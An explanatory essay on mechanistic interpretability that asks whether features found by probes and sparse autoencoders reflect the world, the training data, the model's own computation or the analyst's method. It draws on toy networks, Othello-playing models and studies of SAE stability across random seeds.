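# Whether learned features in a model describe the world or only the model's internal algorithm

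## What a feature is and what it could be a feature of

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers by computing many intermediate ones. It gets its settings from training on examples instead of from a programmer. In research on how these networks work, a *feature* is a quantity that researchers read from the intermediate numbers and propose as a unit of the network's computation. They usually name features after things outside the network, such as a colour, a year of birth or the speed of a ball. A name like "speed" suggests that training has put part of the world's structure into the network, but it could mean only that one internal number rises and falls with speed in the examples the researchers happened to collect.

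The difference matters most to people who hope to learn about the world by studying networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI system which outperforms human-designed tools in some science is representing something about the world that people do not yet know, and that scientists could learn it by studying the system's internals. They could learn protein chemistry or medicine this way only if the features describe the world and not just the network's own way of calculating.

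### From an input to a feature value

Suppose a network predicts where a thrown ball will land. Its input is a short video clip of the throw, stored as a list of pixel brightnesses, and its output is one number, the distance in metres. The network computes this number in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Training compares the predicted distance with the true one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, but nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers should stand for.

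The list of numbers that one layer produces for one input x is the *activation*, written h(x). In Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized language model, an activation contains 4,096 numbers for each piece of text. Let it contain three here. Suppose a throw at 10 metres per second gives the activation (0.3, 0.8, −0.6) and a throw at 20 metres per second gives (0.1, 1.6, −1.2). Each is a point in three-dimensional space, and a *direction* w is an arrow of length one in that same space. The feature value is how far the activation reaches along the arrow:

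z(x) = w·h(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + w₃h₃(x)

With w = (0, 0.8, −0.6), the slow throw gives z = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and the fast throw gives z = 1.28 + 0.72 = 2. The speed is ten times z.

A single neuron, meaning one entry in the list, is the special case where w has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Researchers started with neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed one way this can happen. They trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The arrows overlap, so each feature shows up faintly in the readings of the others, but the features are so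 rarely active together that the overlap causes little error.

Elhage and colleagues also give a mechanical reason to look for directions. The next layer begins by multiplying and adding, so a neuron there can read anything stored along a direction in a single step. This makes directions convenient, but it does not account for every feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several features that do not fit on a straight line and treats the linear view as an approximation that holds in some settings.

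The most common way to find w is to fit a *probe*, a simple predictor, to the model's activations. For the ball, a researcher gathers clips with known speeds and computes the w and offset b that bring w·h(x) + b closest to the true speed, usually by minimizing the total squared error. The score is R², the share of the variation in speed that the probe accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. A high R² shows that a researcher can extract the speed from the activation, but not whether the rest of the network does so.

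An *intervention* addresses the second question. The researcher replaces h(x) with h(x) + δw, which raises the feature value by exactly δ, then runs the remaining layers as usual and checks whether the output changes as expected.

Both tools need a researcher who already has speed in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

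h(x) ≈ s₁(x)d₁ + s₂(x)d₂ + … + sₘ(x)dₘ

Here m is several times larger than the number of entries in h(x), and for any one input nearly all the strengths sᵢ are zero. Training picks the directions dᵢ, and a rule for computing the strengths from h(x), so as to minimise

‖h(x) − Σ sᵢ(x)dᵢ‖² + λ Σ |sᵢ(x)|

averaged over many inputs. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many directions at once. The researcher then looks at the inputs that make a given sᵢ large and gives it a name. Nothing in the formula mentions speed, balls or the landing point, and the researcher sets both m and λ by hand.

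### What researchers mean by the word

Some of the confusion about features arises because the word is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" both for a component inside the network and for a property of the input. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* and the second the *content*. In the ball network, the vehicle is the direction w and the content, if it has any, is the ball's speed. "The network has a speed feature" can therefore be a claim about the direction w itself or about what w represents, and the two claims need different evidence.

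Beyond that, three definitions are in use, and people switch between them without notice.

The usual definition is that features are the primitives of the algorithm the network runs, much as variables are the primitives of a computer program. Finding them would then be like recovering source code from a compiled program. This is the most demanding definition, and it assumes that there is one clean algorithm to recover and that people could recognise it. Recognising the algorithm is hard even in very small networks. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by a method based on waves, which researchers only understood in retrospect. Researchers' explanation of how one of its layers multiplies the waves together has changed more than once since.

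In practice, most researchers use a looser definition, in which a feature is a noticeable property of the input that the network represents in such a way that manipulating the representation changes the output sensibly. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose strength both predicts a concept and causally affects related behaviour. They add that finding one such structure does not rule out others. For instance, a direction that steers a language model towards refusing requests may be one of several ways the model represents refusal.

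Theorists often simply assume that features exist. In their pentagon experiment, Elhage and colleagues made up the feature values themselves and fed them to the network as input. This is a good way to study how networks store features, but it can't be used to find the features of a real network, because nobody has a list of them.

In the same paper, Elhage and colleagues also attempted a general definition of a feature, which people still cite. They considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then a blend such as "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. They considered requiring that people understand the property, but a protein-folding network might depend on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. They settled, for working purposes, on properties of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing", though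 they called this "slightly circular" and said they were not very attached to it. Under this definition, being a feature depends on both the input and what large networks tend to do, so the definition cannot settle whether features belong to the world or to networks. It also suggests that there is one correct list of features, which Lewis Smith disputes in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

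### Four readings of one direction

Suppose a researcher studying the ball network finds w and reports that z(x) correlates with speed at an R² of 0.99. This finding could be about at least four things.

It could be a finding about the *world*, in which case the ball has a speed whether or not any network processes the clip, and z tracks that speed. The claim fails if there is no such quantity to track, and physicists and philosophers do argue about whether velocity is a property of a body or a term in a description. More often it fails because z stops tracking speed when the circumstances change. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested for this in three video-generating models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated rolling, colliding and flying balls with exact values for speed, heading, momentum and gravity, and fitted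 probes for these to the models' activations. Then they changed the scene: a checkerboard floor instead of a wooden one, a soda can instead of a ball, a slanted camera instead of an overhead one, five balls instead of two. They held each probe's direction fixed and readjusted only its scale and offset, using ten clips from the new scene. The median R² fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan, from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX, and from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora. A good score on familiar scenes is therefore not enough to establish that a probe will still track the same quantity when the scene changes.

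It could instead be a finding about the *data set*, namely that z and speed go together because of how somebody gathered the clips. Sharkey and colleagues cite image networks that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The fingers are real, but their association with fish is specific to the photographs.

A subtler problem can arise with the ball network. Suppose every clip shows a throw at 45 degrees. From ground level and without air resistance, the ball lands at a distance of v²/g, where v is the speed and g is 9.8 metres per second squared, so speed and distance determine each other. The network has to output distance, so some internal number will certainly track it, and that number will look like a speed feature. For speeds spread evenly between 10 and 20 metres per second, speed and its square have a correlation of 0.996, so a direction that encodes only distance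 would still predict speed with an R² of 0.99.

New throws at 15 degrees would show whether w tracks speed or distance. The distance is v² sin(2θ)/g, where θ is the angle of the throw, so a ball thrown at 20 metres per second would now land at about 20 metres instead of 41. For that throw, z stays at 2 if w tracks speed and drops to about 1.3 if w tracks distance. The data-set reading is false when the correlation with speed holds up in tests like this one, which break the accidental correlations in the original data. Kneifl and colleagues had the same difficulty with momentum and kinetic energy, which correlate at 0.85 in their collisions, making it hard to tell which of them a model encodes.

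Unlike the other two readings, the *model* reading claims that the network uses z, with later layers computing the landing point from it. If so, pushing the activation for the slow 45-degree throw along w until z goes from 1 to 2 should raise the predicted distance from about 10 metres to about 41. If the prediction stays at 10, the network is not using w, however well w correlates with speed.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted a probe for year of birth to Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They then took the activation for one person, swapped in another person's value along the probe's direction, and checked the model's prediction of the decade of birth. The prediction should have moved towards the second person's decade, but the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along a direction they found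 by searching directly for this effect reduced the error to 6.4, so the model does have a usable direction for birth year. The probe's direction was at 84.7 degrees to it, nearly a right angle.

Passing the test is not quite proof either. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a direction which steers the output is a control handle, which may mix several concepts or push the network through a route it does not normally take. Still, a failed intervention is strong evidence that the model does not read the direction, more so than a good probe score is evidence that it does.

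The last candidate is the *analyst's method*. On this reading w is a product of the procedure that found it, and a researcher who made other reasonable choices would have found something else. "Speed" may still be a handy label for monitoring the network or summarising what it does. Emneby and colleagues show how far the procedure can matter. Along each independent axis of variation in the activations, their probe assigns the weight

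weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights that the researcher chooses. With λ at zero, an axis along which the activations hardly vary has a tiny denominator, so a small chance covariance with birth year turns into an enormous weight. That is how the useless direction came about. Emneby and colleagues then raised λ to 10,000 and left everything else alone. The new direction lay 26.3 degrees from the one that works, and its swaps brought the error down to 7.1. The network, the prompts and the birth years were the same both times.

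For the ball network, the method reading is false if probes with different penalties, SAEs of different sizes and a direct search for intervention effects all find roughly the same w. The reading is better supported if a larger SAE replaces the single speed direction with separate directions for slow, medium and fast throws.

These readings can be true together. If z keeps tracking speed when the angle, the ball and the camera change, and if pushing z moves the predicted landing point as v²/g requires, then speed is both a *world variable*, fixed by the state of the ball, and a *model variable*, used by later layers. It would then be a mistake to ask whether speed is "really" in the world or in the algorithm. Other combinations also occur. A network that relies on fishermen's fingers has a model variable that is tied to its data set. Birth year is a world variable, but Llama-2-7B does not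 use the direction that the first probe found.

Evidence for one reading does not automatically support another, though researchers often treat it as if it did. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the insides of models and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Kneifl and colleagues did intervene on their video models. In all three, they made balls that would have rolled left roll right, and they succeeded more often than a written instruction did. But they could steer only the ball's heading, not its speed. They also steered with different vectors from the ones that had held up across changes of scene. Steering used a separate vector for every patch of the video, while the scene tests used a single vector for the average over the ball. The study therefore has good evidence that heading is a world variable these models encode, and good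 evidence that they use something closely related to it, but no single direction passed both tests.

Physics is the usual comparison, both because a simulator supplies the true value of every quantity and the laws predict what an intervention should do, and because people have had the same argument about the terms of physics. Joshi and colleagues cite the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held in 1905 that the things a theory posits may change from one scientific revolution to the next while the relations in its equations persist.

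## Structure in the data that the model does not use

A network computes its activations from its inputs, so any pattern in the inputs can reappear in the activations, whether or not the network uses it. In their post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that this undermines much of the research on features. They criticise any method that breaks one layer's activations into parts without looking at what later layers do with them. SAEs work this way, as does principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Chughtai and Bushnaq claim that such methods tend to find *features of the activations* instead of *features of the model*.

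One proposal defines the features of the activations as the set that gives the shortest description of the activations, in bits. It defines the features of the model as the set that gives the simplest diagram of the whole computation, with a node for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature helps to compute another. The two sets need not be the same.

### Two small networks

In one example, a network computes a function of two numbers, x and y. Every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network processes x and y separately and never uses the relation between them.

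Suppose a model's inputs are points on a circle, with x = cos t and y = sin t. The first layer passes both numbers on unchanged, so h = (x, y), and the second layer computes x + 2y. A small nonlinear probe on h will recover the angle t almost perfectly, and a sparse autoencoder with enough directions will find ones that each respond to a short arc of the circle. A researcher who plots the activations will see the circle and may well think it is important.

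The network doesn't compute with the angle, though, as a mixed activation shows. Combining x from the input at 0 degrees, (1, 0), with y from the input at 90 degrees, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which lies off the circle at an angle of 45 degrees. If the network worked from the angle, it would output 2.12, as it does for the point on the circle at 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71). It actually outputs 3, which is 1 + 2 × 1.

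The angle t could still be a real variable in the world. If x and y were the position and velocity of a pendulum making small swings, in suitable units, t would be the phase of the swing. Chughtai and Bushnaq think unused structure like this is normal in real data. Training data reflect far more statistical relationships than a network of limited size can learn to use, so many unused ones will be visible in its activations. Fully understanding a model's activations could therefore be harder than fully understanding the model.

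Their other example needs no coincidence in the data. A layer of ten neurons takes a single number x, and the network has to output x². Chughtai and Bushnaq leave the weights to training, but a set that works for x between −5 and 5 is easy to write down. Five neurons handle positive inputs and five handle negative ones:

aₖ = ReLU(x − k) and bₖ = ReLU(−x − k), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is

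a₀ + 2a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃ + 2a₄ + b₀ + 2b₁ + 2b₂ + 2b₃ + 2b₄

For x = 3, the a neurons are (3, 2, 1, 0, 0), the b neurons are all zero, and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Between whole numbers, the output is too high by at most 0.25.

The output weights (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2) define one direction in a ten-dimensional space. Movement along the nine directions perpendicular to it does not change the output. One of these nine is a₀ − b₀, which always equals x, so a linear probe for x would score an R² of 1. But adding 2 to a₀ and subtracting 2 from b₀ leaves the output for x = 3 at 5 + 4 + 2 − 2 = 9.

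PCA is bad at finding the x² direction here. For inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5, the activations vary most along a direction that separates positive from negative inputs. The output weights cancel exactly along that direction, because x and −x have the same square. Chughtai and Bushnaq predicted that PCA or an SAE would probably miss the x² direction. A reader who tried PCA found two dominant directions, because positive and negative inputs activate different neurons.

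In an example this small, anyone can find the one direction that matters by looking at the output weights, but Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a larger case where people could be misled. A hypothetical layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each of which needs ten neurons. The functions have to share neurons, so their ten-dimensional spaces overlap, and each space may contain only one direction that later layers use. An SAE would return many directions from these spaces. Most would look meaningful because they respond to inputs from some recognisable subtask, but almost none would line up with the directions the network uses.

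### Conditions for representation

In both examples the activations carry information that the network doesn't use. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this distinction into a set of tests. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, Harding gives three conditions for saying that activations h represent a property Z:

- *Information*: h carries information about Z.
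- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible for h to get Z wrong for some input.

A successful probe meets only the first. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus that error is a guaranteed minimum for the information. Suppose Z is the sign of x in the ten-neuron layer and both signs are equally common. Then H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.1 bits proves that h carries at least 0.9 bits about the sign. The layers after h don't appear anywhere in this calculation. A researcher could delete them and the probe would score exactly the same.

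To test Use, Harding proposes an intervention that makes Z harder to decode from h without changing any other information in h. If the output gets worse, the network was using Z. Researchers don't know how the later layers decode information, so the intervention has to make Z harder to decode for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Harding doesn't specify which probes those are.

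A similar test for misrepresentation is to correct what h conveys about Z and see whether the output improves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example in which misrepresentation helps explain a network's error. Part of the network should detect whether two inputs match, but it signals a match when they differ, and the network outputs the wrong label.

In the ten-neuron layer, the sign of x meets the first condition and fails the others. Replacing the activations for x = 3 with the average of those for 3 and −3 sets both the a neurons and the b neurons to (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). No probe can then recover the sign, but the output is still 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. Swapping in the activations for −3 instead would make a probe read the wrong sign, but the output would still be 9, so there is nothing to correct.

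The value of x² passes all three tests. Moving the activation along the output weights until the value read out through them is 16 instead of 9 makes the network output 16. The layer can misrepresent x² even without intervention. At x = 2.5, the value read out is 6.5 instead of 6.25, and correcting it would correct the output.

The circle is harder to test. The angle meets the Information condition, but Harding's test for Use requires an intervention that erases the angle while keeping both x and y, which is impossible because x and y together fix the angle. Moving the activation along the circle from 0 to 90 degrees changes the output from 1 to 2, and a careless researcher would conclude that the network uses the angle. The mixed input (1, 1) is a better test because it breaks the relation between x and y, and the output then follows x and y rather than the angle. The angle also fails Misrepresentation,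 because no later step depends on it and so nothing would count as the network getting it wrong.

Not everyone accepts the last condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt it with the slogan "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Harding treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. This dispute matters little here, because structure that the model ignores already fails the Use condition.

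### Features in networks with random weights

If activations inherit structure from the data, then a network that has learned nothing should have readable features too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the activations of each trained model and of three random versions of it. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word at the input. As a control, they gave every word in the trained model a new random embedding each time it appeared, so two occurrences of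 "dog" had unrelated embeddings.

Heap and colleagues automatically scored 100 features from each SAE. A separate language model, Llama 3.1 70B, was given passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to classify whether the words marked in a passage were those on which the feature was active. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

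In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs' scores for reconstructing activations were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

Part of the explanation may be that a random layer preserves sparse structure in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero values, such as indicators of which word is present, and D packs it into a shorter list. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This is the same z written along different directions, so an SAE can still find it. The control has no stable z to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs, in toy models, that random networks can make data look sparser than it was, and they leave open which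 effect matters more.

The random and trained models had quite different features. Features in the random models mostly responded to one word or a few, at every depth. For example, one was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and Llama described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, and some of these broader features also had accurate descriptions.

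Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average score isn't evidence that an SAE has found something training created, not that SAEs never find such things. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, other researchers accepted the result but blamed part of it on the automatic scoring. The "Stark" description makes that plausible. Still, a feature for "Stark" in a random network reflects real structure in English text, and the network can't have learned it.

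### A board inside a network trained on move lists

Language is a hard case because so many concepts have their own word. Board games are easier, and earlier researchers found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. The most thorough studies concern Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

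In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, such as "A4", with no rules and no indication that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

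They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not far below the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, against 25% for the random network. Unlike the SAE scores, these error rates clearly distinguished the trained network from the random one, so training had created something that the nonlinear probes could read.

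To test whether the network used the encoded board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe read the disc there as the other colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones as errors. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. They followed the altered board even when no legal game could have produced it. The encoded board therefore meets the Use condition. It also meets Misrepresentation, because altering it makes the network predict moves that fit the false board instead of the real game.

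Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the representation is linear when each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or empty, from the standpoint of the player whose turn it is. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. "Mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's, so a direction for "black" would have to reverse at every turn, but a linear probe has one fixed direction. A nonlinear probe can combine "mine" with whose turn it is, which would explain why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes worked.

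Interventions also became simpler. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average, or to erase it, with 0.02. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing one layer has an effect, but editing several works better because later layers otherwise pick up unedited information from earlier moves.

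We can conclude very little from the 75% accuracy for black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated how much of the board one can predict from where the players placed their discs, without working out which discs change colour. In this analysis, the linear black-and-white probe scored 74.5%, which is below that baseline. The "mine" probe scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

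"Black" and "mine" are both world variables, since the board position and whose turn it is determine each of them. But the network uses a simple direction only for "mine". This makes sense because the rules depend on which player owns each disc and would work the same way if every disc changed colour. A researcher can therefore be right that a network tracks the state of the world and still name the wrong variable.

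The network seems to use its internal board to predict legal moves, but also to have shortcuts that don't need all of it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. They suggest that near the end of a game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network may use simpler tests, such as whether the current player's discs surround a square. Changing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average.

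### Sorting features after finding them

In the discussion under Chughtai and Bushnaq's post, one commenter argued that experiments like these answer much of the worry. Researchers can find candidate features by any method and then intervene on them to sort out which ones the model uses. They can also train the same probe on shuffled labels or on a network with random weights, and distrust any score that barely drops. The commenter granted that a method that found only features of the model would be better, but thought that reliable sorting would help people develop one.

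Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that an intervention gives some evidence that a feature is causal, but don't think this is ambitious enough. They ask how a researcher would tell a true feature from a direction that is merely close to it. In the ten-neuron layer, for example, a researcher might propose the direction that weights all ten neurons equally. It lies within 13 degrees of the output weights, and a push along it moves the output 98% as far as a push along the weights themselves, so it would pass a casual test. But the neurons sum to x(x + 1)/2 rather than x², which gives 6 for x = 3 and 10 for x = 4.

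*MetaOthello* (2026) found something similar in networks trained on several versions of Othello's rules at once. The probe directions for one version could change the board in another almost as well as that version's own directions, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. Interventions are good at ruling out directions that have no effect, such as a₀ − b₀, but much worse at choosing between directions that all have one.

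SAE directions do poorly even on the easier test. *Finding Features in Transformers* pushed the activations of three language models along different kinds of direction and measured the change near the last layer. One kind was the average difference between matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. Small pushes along these directions produced a clear response, while SAE directions needed much larger pushes, about as large as random directions did. These preliminary results are what we would expect if many SAE features describe the model's activations but not its computation.

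Another commenter asked whether it matters if an SAE divides things differently from the model. If an SAE finds "red square" where the model has separate features for colour and shape, people still learn that the model represents something red and square. They can also add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of red. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that one could defend raw neurons in the same way. The neurons describe the activations perfectly, and every feature is some combination of them, yet nobody thinks a list of neurons explains a model. They think the whole job is to find the right combinations from how later layers use them. The commenter answered that "red square" is readable, unlike a list of neurons, and that a complete readable account would be a great achievement even if it divided things differently from the model.

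Chughtai and Bushnaq would build information about later layers into the method from the start. For instance, a method could use *gradients*, which measure how much the output changes when each neuron changes slightly. In the ten-neuron layer, the gradient is (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2) for every input, so it gives the right direction immediately. They doubt that any public technique in its basic form handles all their examples. But they concede that the examples don't prove that studying activations is hopeless, which is why the title includes "may be".

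Whether the model uses a feature matters more for some purposes than for others. A readable feature that usually accompanies some behaviour may be good enough for monitoring a model. A scientist who wants to know what a network has learned about proteins needs more than a readable feature, because the feature may reflect structure in the protein data that ordinary statistics could have found without the network.

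## Features that change with the method of analysis

Different methods of analysis give different lists of candidate features for the same model. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks many researchers have tacitly assumed that one list is correct. Smith calls this assumption the *strong feature hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, directions in activation space account for everything a network computes with, and each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand on its own, such as "dog" or "Arabic text". If both were true, a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely, and people could check a model for safety by reading the list.

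Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but gives several reasons to doubt that they represent everything this way. One is that nobody has a good test for whether a concept is simple. "Dog" seems simple, but it also covers greyhounds and poodles, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both. A network might also need something like the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. The counter matters to the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output, so looking at the inputs that activate such a feature would tell a researcher very little.

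Smith's other main objection is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched through many possible continuations and the first move did better on average. The preference comes from the whole search, and there may be no internal number that represents the reason. Likewise, finding an "Arabic" feature does not show how the network recognises Arabic. Smith later thought the original post had been too cautious, and that its title should have said the hypothesis was wrong instead of saying that it could be.

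These objections don't rule out the weaker position that each network has one correct list of directions but people can't understand every direction on it. That position depends on whether anything picks out one list over the others.

### Ten colours and ten shapes

Smith uses coloured shapes to show how a method can pick the wrong list. Suppose a layer of a vision model represents objects that come in ten colours and ten shapes. It has one direction for each colour and one for each shape, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation for a red square is

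h = c_red + s_square

The next layer has 20 detectors, one for each colour and each shape. The red detector computes c_red · h, which is 1 for every red object, whatever its shape.

A researcher could describe these activations with the 20 separate directions, two of which are active for each object. They could instead use 100 directions, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. SAE directions have length one, so the direction for red squares would be (c_red + s_square)/√2, with a strength of √2.

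| | 20 separate features | 100 combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Features active per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
| Connections to the 20 detectors | 20 | 200 |

An SAE is trained to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the 100 combined features have the lower loss, with a penalty of 1.41λ compared with 2λ. But they make the red detector harder to explain, because the researcher has to draw a connection from each of the ten kinds of red object (last row of the table). The SAE's loss doesn't include the next layer, so it doesn't account for these extra connections.

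The result also depends on how large the researcher makes the SAE. An SAE with room for only 20 directions can't store 100 combinations, so it would probably find the separate colours and shapes. A larger SAE applied to the same model would find the combinations.

*Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated song lyrics about interpretability research, points out that an SAE can split one concept across several features without increasing the penalty. Two copies of a direction with strengths of 0.5 each have the same total strength as one copy with a strength of 1, so the penalty doesn't favor either option.

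### Animals and their attributes

The colour example has a right answer, which the SAE misses because it ignores the next layer. Lucius Bushnaq describes a harder case, in which no single list of features would be right. A hypothetical language model has directions for 1,000 animals, all within a 50-dimensional space. The 50 axes are attributes such as size and furriness, so every animal is also a combination of attributes. Some circuits (small parts of the network that each do one job) read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read the attributes, for example to work out that a furry animal could be a problem for someone with allergies.

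A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let the axes be size and furriness, and let the direction for "bear" be (0.8, 0.6). When the model processes the word "bear", the activation is (0.8, 0.6). The bear circuit reads 1, the size circuit reads 0.8, and the furriness circuit reads 0.6. All three numbers are variables that the model uses. But an SAE has to write the activation as a sum, and

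1 × bear + 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness = (1.6, 1.2)

which is twice the activation. The researcher can keep the bear feature or the two attributes. Keeping all three and halving their strengths would fix the sum, but then none of the strengths would match what the circuits read.

In the full example, a list of animals makes the animal circuits simple but gives the size circuit 1,000 connections, while a list of attributes makes the size circuit simple but gives each animal circuit 50 connections.

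Several readers objected that the attributes are the real units, since this model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that one could say the same of neurons, because every direction is a combination of neurons, and that the elephant direction is special because a circuit reads it. This seems right to me about what the model uses, but it creates a problem for the strong feature hypothesis. It may be that the circuits read a definite set of directions, but that no list of directions both includes them all and adds up to the activations.

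### Changing the seed, the size and the data

These examples are invented, but researchers can test how much the list changes in real models by repeating an analysis with one thing changed. The smallest change is to the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the directions as similar as possible overall, once using the directions the SAEs read and once using the directions they write. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less) each time.

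SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the language model Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had accurate descriptions, so a feature can make sense to people and still not reappear with another seed.

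The percentages depend on the method. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that penalise the sum of feature strengths than for *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that people shouldn't treat its features as the complete set the model "truly" uses.

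*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the disagreement concerns features that contribute little to the model's predictions. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. They then removed features from the reconstructed activations and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next word. Removing features that reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs worsened its predictions much more than removing four times as many that reappeared in at most 5%. The features that rarely reappeared were often about spelling or punctuation.

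The directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but together they filled much the same region of activation space each time, so the features weren't random. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with axes pointing north and east, and another with axes pointing north-east and south-east. None of the axes coincide, but both SAEs have found the same plane. In a region with more dimensions, the axes can also be far enough apart to fail the 46-degree test. For these features, the shared region is more plausibly a fact about the activations than any of the axes are.

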